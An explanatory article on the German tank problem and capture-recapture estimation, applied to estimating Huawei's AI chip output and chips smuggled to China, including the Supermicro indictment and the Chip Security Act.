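# The German tank problem as a model for estimating hidden AI chip stocks and capabilities

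## How serial numbers revealed German tank production

The German tank problem is a statistical problem: estimating how many consecutively numbered items exist from the numbers on a random sample. The name comes from the Second World War, when British and American analysts studied the markings on captured German equipment to work out how much Germany was producing. Anyone who wants to know how many AI chips (the processors that train and run AI systems) a country has made in secret must likewise estimate a total from a few observed items. Serial numbers suit that case, in which a producer hides its whole output. Estimating a hidden part of a known producer's output, such as chips smuggled past export controls, requires other methods. One is capture-recapture, which estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists of its members.

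### Tires, tanks and wheels

*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 1947) gives the fullest account of the wartime work. The Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began the work with tires in early 1943. British experts had already collected markings from about 2,000 tires, some from aircraft shot down over Britain and some from supply dumps in North Africa, and had used the markings mainly to identify the makers. But each tire also carried a serial number and a two-letter code for its month and year of manufacture.

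The analysts first had to work out how the numbering ran. Tire makers used date codes so that dealers could tell a tire's age but customers could not. Fulda used the letters of FULDA MUNSTER for the twelve months. Continental, the largest firm, used the letters of Braunschweig in scrambled order. The analysts accepted this only when a bigger sample showed that the gaps between one month's serial numbers and the next were no larger than the gaps within a month. Once they had the dates and the series, they could estimate monthly output. Their estimate for early 1943 was 175,500 tires a month. German statistics later gave a monthly average of 186,100 for that year, while other Allied methods had produced estimates of between 900,000 and 1.2 million.

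The analysts next studied tanks, then trucks, guns, flying bombs and rockets. The first tank study used about 1,200 chassis numbers, most of them from captured documents such as log books and repair records. Each type of tank had its own series of numbers, and a central authority allotted bands within it to the makers. Two models of the same type never shared a block of 100, so a factory skipped the rest of the block whenever it changed the design. To correct for the skipped numbers, the analysts looked at the last two digits, which showed where each number fell in its block. If the factories had filled every block, about a quarter of the sample would have come from each quarter of the block. Among Mark II tanks, 42% of the numbers fell in the lowest quarter and only 10% in the highest. The analysts used proportions like these to compute how full the blocks were.

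Gearbox numbers were much easier to use. They ran in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank, so the Division could estimate production from a handful of captured vehicles, after allowing for replacement gearboxes. By January 1945 it knew how many Mark V tanks (Panthers) Germany had built in November.

The first tank report cut the accepted figure for Germany's total tank production from about 40,000 to at most 14,000, and the figure for 1942 from about 18,000 to 3,400. After the war Ruggles and Brodie compared three months with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry:

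| Month | German records | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The intelligence column comes from a joint British and American assessment of August 1942. Its figures were four and a half to eight times too high. The serial-number estimates missed by 10% for June 1941 and 4% for August 1942. The estimate for June 1940 was 39% too high, a large error but still much smaller than the intelligence assessment's. All three estimates were retrospective, since the serial-number work began only in 1943.

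A later, more urgent study came just before D-Day, when army intelligence heard rumors that Germany was building Panther tanks in large numbers. The analysts had two Panthers, and they examined the rubber road-wheel tires, each marked with its mold number. (Some retellings give the count as 64 wheels from the two tanks, but Ruggles and Brodie count 48 on a single tank.) All 48 tires on the older Panther came from one plant. Their mold numbers ran from 1 to 9, and every number appeared at least three times, so the plant clearly had nine molds. Three firms had supplied the tires on the newer tank. The analysts had about 20 tires from one of these firms. The highest mold number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so they estimated that the firm had about 80 molds.

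British wheel makers then told the analysts how many wheels that many molds could produce. After deducting spares and assuming that the molds were working at capacity, the analysts estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. A second calculation, based on the ratio of molds to tanks for other German types, gave a similar result. Germany actually built 276 that month. The match was probably this close partly by luck, because the estimate depended on British experience of wheel making and a guess about capacity as well as the count of molds.

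### Deriving the estimator

The general solution uses the same idea as the step from 77 to 80, which adds one average gap to the highest serial number. Let N be the unknown total, k the number of items seen, and m the highest serial number among them, called the sample maximum. We assume that the numbering starts at 1 and that every set of k items is equally likely to be seen. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) gives the full algebra.

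They begin with the probability that the highest number in the sample, M, takes a particular value m. There are C(N, k) possible samples, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In a sample whose maximum is m, one item carries the number m and the other k − 1 come from the m − 1 numbers below it. So, for m between k and N,

P(M = m) = C(m − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k).

The average of M over all possible samples is the sum of m × P(M = m). Two identities simplify it: m × C(m − 1, k − 1) equals k × C(m, k), and the terms C(k, k), C(k + 1, k) and so on up to C(N, k) add up to C(N + 1, k + 1). Hence

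E[M] = k × C(N + 1, k + 1) / C(N, k) = k(N + 1)/(k + 1).

With four items, in other words, the maximum lies on average four fifths of the way to N + 1. Solving for N, and putting the observed m in place of its average, gives the estimate

N̂ = m(1 + 1/k) − 1.

France (2026) derives the same formula more quickly in *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, a paper on robots that track odors. There are k gaps below and between the k observed numbers. Together they hold the m − k unseen numbers below m, an average of m/k − 1 per gap. Nothing distinguishes the gap above m from the others, so the estimate adds the average gap to m, which gives m + m/k − 1.

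No unbiased rule, meaning one that is right on average, can do better. O'Neill (2022), in *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement*, proves the two facts behind this. One is that, given the maximum m, the other serial numbers are a random draw from the numbers below it, whatever N is, so they carry no further information about N. An analyst can therefore take any unbiased rule and replace its estimate for each sample with its average estimate over all samples that have the same maximum. The new rule is still unbiased, depends only on m, and gives estimates that vary no more than the original rule's.

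The other fact is that only one unbiased rule of that kind exists. Two such rules would differ by some function of m that averages zero for every N. If N equals k, the only possible maximum is k, so the function must be zero there; raise N by one and it must be zero at k + 1 as well, and so on upward. Statisticians call the general result the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem, and they call the winning rule the minimum-variance unbiased estimator. Its variance is

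(N − k)(N + 1) / (k(k + 2)).

When the sample is a small part of the total, the standard deviation is thus roughly N/k. Doubling the sample therefore about halves the typical error, whereas most sampling problems require four times the data to do so. An obvious alternative is to double the average serial number and subtract one. This rule is also unbiased, but its variance, (N − k)(N + 1)/(3k), is twice as large for a sample of four and eleven times as large for a sample of 31. It can also give a total smaller than a serial number the analyst has already seen. However, Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2018) point out in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* that a slightly biased rule may scatter less than any unbiased one, so one might question whether being right on average deserves such priority.

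### Goodman and the wartime analysts

The statistician Leo Goodman published the estimator in his 1952 article "Serial Number Analysis," which also gave a confidence interval and a version for series whose first number is unknown. The wartime work motivated him, but he had no part in it, having turned 17 a few days before Japan surrendered.

Ruggles and Brodie print no general formula, though many accounts assume that the analysts in London used Goodman's formula before he published it. France attributes the figure of 169 for June 1940 to the estimator, and O'Neill credits it with beating the intelligence services. For tanks, Ruggles and Brodie describe the correction for half-empty blocks, the gearbox series and the dates on components. Their mold calculation comes very close to Goodman's rule, which gives 79.85 for m = 77 and k = 20, so the analysts had the idea for at least that problem,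 though not the theorem.

O'Neill concludes from the wartime record that the estimator is fairly robust when the sampling is not quite random. But if analysts corrected the tank figures a good deal by hand, the record is better evidence of their skill in working out the numbering system than of the formula's robustness.

### A sample of four

Suppose four captured tanks carry the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60. Then k = 4, m = 60 and the estimate is 60 × 1.25 − 1 = 74 tanks.

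The estimate of 74 is imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval of 60 to 127. The chance that all four numbers fall within the lowest fraction x of the series is about x⁴, which is 5% when x is 0.473. If the highest number, 60, lay any lower in the series than that, the chance of drawing four numbers that low would be under 5%. Dividing 60 by 0.473 gives the upper limit of 127. This calculation treats the draws as independent, but the same tank can't be captured twice, and an exact count that allows for this lowers the limit to 125.

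The Bayesian approach gives a probability for every possible total instead of a single estimate. The analyst starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities they assigned to the totals before seeing any serial numbers, and multiplies each one by the probability of the observed sample under that total. If the prior probabilities are equal for all totals up to some very high limit, the resulting distribution for this sample is zero below 60, peaks at 60 and falls slowly from there. Its median is about 74.5, almost the same as Goodman's estimate, and its mean is 88.5.

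The mean and median differ because the distribution is lopsided. The total cannot be below 60, but it could be 150 or 200. Such totals are improbable, but they pull the mean above the median, which doesn't depend on how far above it they lie. This long tail also raises the top of the Bayesian 95% range to 159. Goodman's estimate of 74 is compatible with these results because his rule is right on average over many samples from one fixed total, while the Bayesian mean averages over the possible totals given the one sample observed.

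An analyst who knows something about factory capacity can include it in the prior. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) shows how much difference this makes, using three tanks numbered 3, 14 and 15 from a true total of 20. With a prior that rules out totals above 35, the median estimate is 19 and the 80% range is 15 to 25. Raising the ceiling to 70 moves the median only to 20, but raises the top of the range to 29. With nine more tanks, the range shrinks to 19 or 20. The prior therefore matters mostly in the upper tail and mostly when the sample is small, as an intelligence service's sample is likely to be.

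### When the first number is unknown

So far the series has started at 1. If it might start anywhere, the maximum by itself is useless, and the estimate has to rely on the spread s, the highest observed number minus the lowest. Now there is an unseen stretch at each end, so the analyst adds two average gaps instead of one:

N̂ = s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1.

For the four tanks, s is 41 and the estimate is about 67. Cheng and colleagues give the variance of this estimate as 2(N − k)(N + 1)/((k − 1)(k + 2)). For a sample of four, that is 2.7 times the variance when the starting number is known. If the starting number is unknown, a single tank yields no estimate.

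Goodman published this version in 1952, though Clark and colleagues say they had not found it in print. In 1954 he tried it on his department's furniture at the University of Chicago. A blog post, *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis*, reworks his example. The 31 desks and bookshelves carried numbers between 83 and 2,787, from which the formula gives a total of about 2,883, compared with the university's actual total of 2,885.

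### Consecutive numbers, a random sample, truthful labels

Office furniture is an easy case. The method requires serial numbers that run consecutively, a random sample and truthful labels. Some wartime estimates failed because these conditions were not met.

The first report on the V-2 rocket estimated that Germany had made at least 670 by mid-September 1944, but the true figure was 1,900. The report missed experimental rockets, which had a separate series of serial numbers and had been used up in tests. A similar difficulty arises when a manufacturer splits its numbering among several factories. For the V-1 flying bomb, the serial numbers were sound, but they came from components. Analysts used them to estimate that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The true figure was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal had held up final assembly.

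The assumption of random sampling failed most badly for assault guns. Field teams neglected them in favor of tanks (one collector was known as "Panther-happy"), and the estimates for 1942 and 1943 were 71% and 62% too low. Aircraft tires made up almost 60% of the tire sample but only 15% of production, so the analysts treated them separately from other tires. If the newest items never reach the sample, the estimate can fall short by almost any amount, whereas a sample of only the newest items overshoots by at most about N/k, the true total divided by the sample size.

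Goodman proposed comparing the spread of the observed numbers with the even spread that random sampling should produce, but this check is weak. The blog post describes a simulation of 100 samples, each with 31 numbers clustered toward the low end of a series of 2,885. The estimates averaged about 1,534, just over half the true total, yet 67 of the samples passed the check.

After 1940 the Germans began to hide makers' names behind three-letter codes, sometimes carelessly. Krupp at Magdeburg, for example, filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code on the same plates. But the Germans left the serial numbers in order. The method needs truthful labels. Of the serial numbers collected, the estimate uses only the highest, so one false label can ruin it. If the fourth tank in the example had carried the number 600 instead of 60, the estimate would have been 749. A producer that wants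 to look stronger than it is can start its numbering high or skip ahead. Assigning numbers at random keeps output secret, and Clark and colleagues observe that many organizations now do this for that reason.

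## Serial numbers on AI chips and what they can reveal

The number of advanced chips a country holds limits how large an AI system it can train and how many users it can serve. Since October 2022, the United States has forbidden companies to send the most capable chips to China without a license, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research organization Epoch AI.

Outsiders therefore want to know how many AI chips China makes for itself and how many chips smugglers have brought in from Nvidia, the leading American designer.

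Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is in a similar position to the German tank factories. Suppose it numbered its Ascend chips from 1 upward and an analyst obtained five at random, the highest numbered 48,000. (The serial numbers in these examples are invented.) Goodman's rule gives 48,000 × 1.2 − 1, or about 57,600 chips. An approximate 95% interval, calculated as for the four tanks, is 48,000 to 87,000.

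Suppose an investigator buys 20 smuggled Nvidia chips in China, and the highest serial number is 3,000,000. The formula estimates that Nvidia has made 3,000,000 × 1.05 − 1, or about 3,150,000, chips. The smuggled chips are spread throughout Nvidia's series, so the highest of the 20 would on average be the same whether smugglers had taken 5,000 chips or 500,000. A larger sample would only improve the estimate of Nvidia's output, which analysts can estimate more easily from its sales.

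So the estimator can be used to estimate a hidden producer's output, but generally not the size of a hidden subset of a known producer's output. In theory, if a smuggler diverted a single unbroken block of serial numbers, the version of the formula that uses the spread of the observed numbers could estimate the size of that block, but the analyst would have to know that no chip in it had gone to a lawful buyer.

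### How chips might break the assumptions

Even for Huawei, the estimate of 57,600 depends on how the company assigns its serial numbers. A chipmaker needs the numbers to be unique so that it can trace faults and honor warranties, but they don't have to be consecutive. An analyst would have to work out the numbering system from the chips, as the wartime analysts did with tires. Huawei also makes several Ascend models, and each may have its own series.

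The accuracy of an estimate also depends on which part carries the serial number. An AI chip consists of one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, packaged with stacks of memory. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025 and calculated that it could have made 1,175,000 with enough memory for all its dies. Estimating the output of finished chips from numbers on the dies would therefore have overstated it by up to 46%, the same mistake the Allies made with the V-1 flying bomb.

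Several factories may make the chips, each using its own range of serial numbers, with unknown gaps between the ranges. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (Miller, Sharma and Yang, 2024, revised February 2026) covers this case. An analyst who can tell which factory made each chip can apply the spread formula to each range and add up the results. For example, six chips numbered 8,000, 14,000, 23,000, 504,000, 511,000 and 514,000 give an estimate of about 600,000 if treated as a single series starting at 1, but only about 50,000 if treated as two series of three chips each (about 30,000 plus 20,000).

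The gap in this example is easy to see, but with many factories and few chips, an analyst can't tell a gap between factories from one left by chance. Miller and colleagues prove that their procedure works when log l / log k is small enough, where l is the number of factories and k is the number of items seen. For ten factories, the ratio is one half with 100 chips and falls only to one quarter with 10,000, so the sample has to grow much faster than the number of factories. They also show that knowing roughly how large the gaps are can improve estimates from small samples by orders of magnitude. For chips, that knowledge might come from a former employee or a leaked packing list.

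The method fails if the company numbers its chips randomly, or if it numbers them in order but encrypts each number before printing it. Encryption is little burden to the company, since it can still decode its own labels.

Sampling is likely to be a problem even if the numbering is perfect. Analysts can't pick chips at random from Huawei's output, so they would have to buy them from a few dealers or examine the servers of a few customers. Chips from the same shipment probably have neighboring numbers. If all five Ascends in the example came from one server, they would provide little more information than a single chip. Counting them as one chip would raise the estimate from 57,600 to about 96,000, and the upper end of the 95% interval from 87,000 to 960,000.

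### Estimating Huawei's output from its parts

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis estimate how many Ascend chips Huawei makes by working out which of the chip's parts will run out first, rather than by using serial numbers.

Patel and colleagues started with the more than 2.9 million dies that Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. They added the output of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which depends on how many silicon wafers SMIC allocates to Ascend chips and on the yield, the share of dies that work. They concluded that the supply of dies would soon stop limiting production.

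The scarce part was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. China had acquired about 13 million stacks from abroad. Samsung shipped 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and the date they took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips, at about eight stacks per chip. It considers a published figure of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025 far too low.

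Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It reaches the 2026 figure by adding up the sources of memory:

| Model | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
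| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, measured in peak 8-bit operations per second. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the share would be at most 6%.

The reasoning resembles that of the Panther study, in which analysts estimated the number of wheels from the number of wheel molds, and the number of tanks from the number of wheels. For the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch starts with the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month, which Epoch expects to grow from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later. It allows five months from a wafer's start to a finished chip, assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, adds a smaller contribution from XMC, and converts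 the usable memory into chips. The wartime analysts got their mold count from captured tires, whereas Epoch takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis's estimates.

Physical hardware still provides evidence, as captured tanks did. A teardown of the 910C cited by Epoch revealed dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Analysts learned from this that Huawei was drawing on foreign stockpiles, and that the size of those stockpiles therefore mattered.

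Epoch AI points out that the 1.5 million figure matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship. But half of that figure, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from another press report about Huawei's plans. The match is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, and both numbers will be wrong if Huawei misses its plans.

SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 shows that an estimate based on a scarce part can also fail if the manufacturer finds a way to do without that part. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected that Huawei could make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that Chinese HBM would suffice for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is similar, as expected, since the two estimates share wafer data. They differ mainly over the 950PR. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for leading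 language models, but Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage at which a model processes its prompt, where memory speed matters less.

### Checking chips against a register

Serial numbers can also help detect and trace smuggled Nvidia chips. Nvidia knows which chips it has made, so an inspector can compare its list with the chips a customer has. This only requires the numbers to be unique, so a random or encrypted series works as well as a consecutive one. An investigator who finds a chip in China can also look up its number and learn who first bought it.

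Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows both the appeal and the limits of such a comparison. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip used for AI) between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia cataloged servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, leaving at least 50,000 unaccounted for.

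The gap doesn't prove that any chips went to China, let alone 50,000. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at a site outside the catalog, and Megaspeed could have sold some to another lawful owner. The two totals also measure different things, since one covers imports and the other covers installed equipment. In Epoch's smuggling model, the range for the number of chips diverted through Megaspeed includes zero. A list of the missing serial numbers would be much better evidence, because investigators could use it to trace individual chips.

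An inspector need not examine every chip to discover that some are gone. Suppose a company should have N chips, D of them are missing, and the inspector picks n serial numbers at random from the maker's list and asks to see those chips. There are C(N, n) possible selections, of which C(N − D, n) contain no missing chip. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n).

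If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks give about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. This chance hardly depends on the size of the company's stock, since it is 95.3% for 10,000 chips and 95.1% for a million. The number of checks needed grows in inverse proportion to the fraction missing, so detecting a loss of one chip in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000. If the Megaspeed gap meant that 50,000 of 136,000 chips were really absent, ten checks would detect the loss 99% of the time.

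The inspector must choose chips to check from the manufacturer's list, because a sample taken from the racks can't include missing chips. If all 300 chips in a sample are found, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the total are missing, so a company with 100,000 chips could still be missing about 1,000.

### Labels without servers

The formula also assumes that the inspector will recognize a missing chip. American prosecutors say a group of smugglers kept inspectors from doing so. In March 2026, the prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro): Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker.

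The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. To deceive Supermicro's compliance team, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. The department says surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for a Commerce Department inspection by removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes.

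Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in its own audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say the inspectors saw dummies and the real machines had already left. The indictment also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-center space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

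China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's plea establishes his own guilt on those counts, but it does not establish Liaw's part in the scheme or every detail of the indictment.

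If a sticker on a dummy satisfies the inspector, the chance of detection is zero however many servers they check. Suppose instead that the inspector spots one dummy in ten. If 1% of the chips are missing and each has been replaced by a labeled dummy, 300 checks reveal the fraud only about 26% of the time, compared with 95% if the inspector spotted every dummy. The obvious remedy is to switch the machine on and have the chip report its identity, which a non-working replica cannot do.

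Smugglers can also put false labels on real chips. EconoTimes reports that in a separate case, prosecutors allege a Houston warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabeled the goods with an invented brand, SANDKYAN. Many of the alleged smuggling routes ran through Southeast Asia. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips would also need a license for export to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

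### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would make exporters verify where their chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of it in March 2026, and by November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on December 3 to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. As of early December, Congress had not voted on the defense bill, so the act was not law.

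*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, under which the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that every covered chip sent abroad has a mechanism for verifying whether it has been illegally diverted. Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, such as on-site audits or signals from the chip that reveal its location. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, in effect creating an official register.

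Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise and calls the post "not deeply researched," objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits. Rehman thinks inspections should come at random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can prepare for them. The Supermicro allegations support this, since the men with the hair dryer evidently knew an inspection was coming. Selecting chips at random helps little if the owner has had a week to stage the warehouse.

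The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, opposes the bill. It said in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that it cannot support "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms," and warned that complex and costly security features could undermine trust in American chips. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement chip tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Six companies have backed the bill, arguing in a letter seen by NBC News that better verification would lead to faster export approvals and more sales.

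The feasibility objection is much stronger against location signals than against audits, which need no new hardware and which the committee's version would accept. But the Supermicro defendants allegedly fooled auditors, so Commerce may have to choose between an untested technology and a method with a poor record. Either way, the requirement would apply only to chips that change hands after it takes effect, not to those already smuggled into China.

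## Estimating smuggled chips from overlapping evidence

The same smuggled chip may appear in a photo in a Shenzhen dealer's advertisement and in an American prosecutor's case file. If investigators can tell which chips appear in both sources, they can use capture-recapture to estimate how many appear in neither.

### Two lists and their overlap

The method comes from biology. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later counts the marked fish in a second catch. Let n1 be the number of items on the first list, n2 the number on the second, r the number on both, and N the unknown total. If appearing on one list has no bearing on appearing on the other, the second list should include about the same share of the first list as of the whole population:

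r / n1 ≈ n2 / N.

Solving for N gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N̂ = n1 × n2 / r.

In a hypothetical case, investigators collect 400 serial numbers from resale listings and 300 from enforcement records, with 12 in both. The listings include 12 of the 300 chips in the enforcement records, or 4%. If the listings also include 4% of all smuggled chips, the total is 400 / 0.04, or 10,000.

This estimate runs high on average when the overlap is small, because r is in the denominator. Four fewer matches would raise it by 5,000, while four more would lower it by only 2,500. With no matches at all, the formula gives no answer. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

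N̂ = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (r + 1) − 1.

Chapman's estimate here is about 9,280. The proof that it is nearly right on average resembles the one for Goodman's rule. If the second list is a random draw, the probability of an overlap of r is C(n1, r) × C(N − n1, n2 − r) / C(N, n2). Since C(n1, r) / (r + 1) equals C(n1 + 1, r + 1) / (n1 + 1), the average of 1/(r + 1) is almost exactly (N + 1) / ((n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)). In this example, the estimate therefore falls short of the true total by less than one chip on average. It is still imprecise, since 12 matches are compatible with totals from about 5,700 to 19,000 at the 95% level.

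If the enforcement agents found some of their suspects by reading the same advertisements, and this doubled the overlap to 24, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would halve to 5,000 even though smugglers had moved the same number of chips.

### How smuggling strains the assumptions

The formula assumes that the population is closed (it doesn't change between the two lists), that items can be matched reliably across the lists, that the lists are independent, and that every item is equally likely to appear on a given list. Advertisements that lead agents to suspects break the independence assumption, and the other assumptions are hardly more likely to hold.

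Smugglers keep bringing in chips, so listings from 2024 and court cases about 2025 would share few chips because they cover different years. Seizures also reduce the overlap, since a chip that customs officers stop at the border never reaches a dealer. Failed matches reduce it too, because a photograph may not show a serial number and smugglers allegedly peel off labels. A smaller overlap makes the estimate too high. If 24 chips are on both lists but the analyst recognizes only 12, the estimate is twice what it should be.

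Differences in visibility usually have the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. Suppose dealers sell 2,000 of 10,000 smuggled chips openly and 8,000 privately, and the open sales supply 300 of the 400 chips in the listings and 240 of the 300 in the enforcement records. The expected overlap is then about 37 chips, nearly all of them from open sales, and the formula gives a total of about 3,300, which leaves out most of the privately sold chips.

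Large cases also make the estimate less certain, because one investigation can expose thousands of chips at once. If all 12 matches came from one consignment, they count as one independent match instead of 12. Counting consignments of that size instead of chips would widen the 95% interval to roughly 1,800 to 400,000.

An analyst with only two lists can't detect these problems from the lists alone. The lists yield three counts (items only on the first, only on the second, and on both), and the model has three unknowns (the total and each list's chance of including an item), so the model can always be made to fit the data.

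### The precedent of modern slavery

Additional lists help with this. In *Modern Slavery: an application of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2014), Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to Britain's Home Office, applied the method to slavery in Britain, which is both hidden and illegal. Police forces, local authorities, charities and other bodies had records of 2,744 potential victims in 2013. Silverman estimated the true number at between 10,000 and 13,000.

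With five lists, for example, a person can appear in 31 combinations, and only the number of people on none of the lists is unknown. To correct for police officers passing cases to a charity, an analyst can fit a model in which some pairs of lists share more people than chance would produce. But the model can't correct for every kind of dependence, because it still has to assume something about how the missing group relates to the rest, and the counts can't be used to test that assumption.

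Whitehead, Jackson, Balch and Francis made this kind of objection in the *Journal of Human Trafficking*, arguing that the British data did not meet the method's assumptions and that the estimate was unreliable. Most of the known victims were on only one list, so the estimate depended on a small number of matches. Binette and Steorts (2022) proposed a test that treats one list as a population of known size and checks whether the overlaps among the other lists within it recover that size. The test can expose a bad model, but it provides no information about people whom no agency could have found.

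Chips are easier to match across lists than people are when the analyst can read their serial numbers. A third list might come from buyers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the nonprofit C4ADS, used Chinese government records to trace restricted Nvidia chips, including some that universities acquired. If such records included serial numbers, analysts could compare them with listings and case files.

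### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI published its estimate of chip smuggling in April 2026, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 in peak 8-bit operations per second. Epoch uses evidence of diversion, when a controlled chip leaves its legal supply chain on the way to a forbidden destination, and of resale, when smuggled chips are sold inside China. It assumes that every smuggled chip goes through both steps (it counts a transfer from a buyer's own shell company as resale), so the estimates from the two kinds of evidence should roughly agree.

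To estimate diversion, Epoch compiled cases from indictments and the press that involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up 89% of the computing power. Epoch discounted the cases for false or exaggerated allegations, using a median accuracy of 80%. It counted between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro indictment, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then divided the result by a detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that appears in public indictments or press investigations.

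For its resale estimate, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger dealers from April to July 2025, when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It then scales the result up to cover all smuggled chips, assuming that about 82% of them pass through dealers.

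| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch thinks the true value has a 90% chance of falling within the 90% interval. To combine the two estimates, Epoch drew random values from each and averaged them, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Epoch acknowledges that this narrows the interval. The combined lower end of 290,000 is higher than that of either estimate because an average is low only when both of its parts are low. The narrowing is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but they may be related because both estimates rely on press investigations. A surge in smuggling that reporters missed would have lowered both.

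As in capture-recapture, Epoch has two incomplete views of one population, but it doesn't know how much they overlap, which the method requires. Five small cases, totaling about 9,000 chips, appear in both bodies of evidence. The *Financial Times* also found that dealers sold over $1 billion worth of chips in about three months of 2025, and it repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers. Some of those servers may have been the ones in the indictment, but Epoch can't tell how many.

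In the invented example, the 12 matches showed that the listings covered 4% of smuggled chips. Without matches, Epoch has to assume the detection rate. It chose a median of about 25%, influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It thinks the rate is higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. This is a fair argument for a wide range, but it gives little reason to prefer a median of 25% to one of 15% or 40%.

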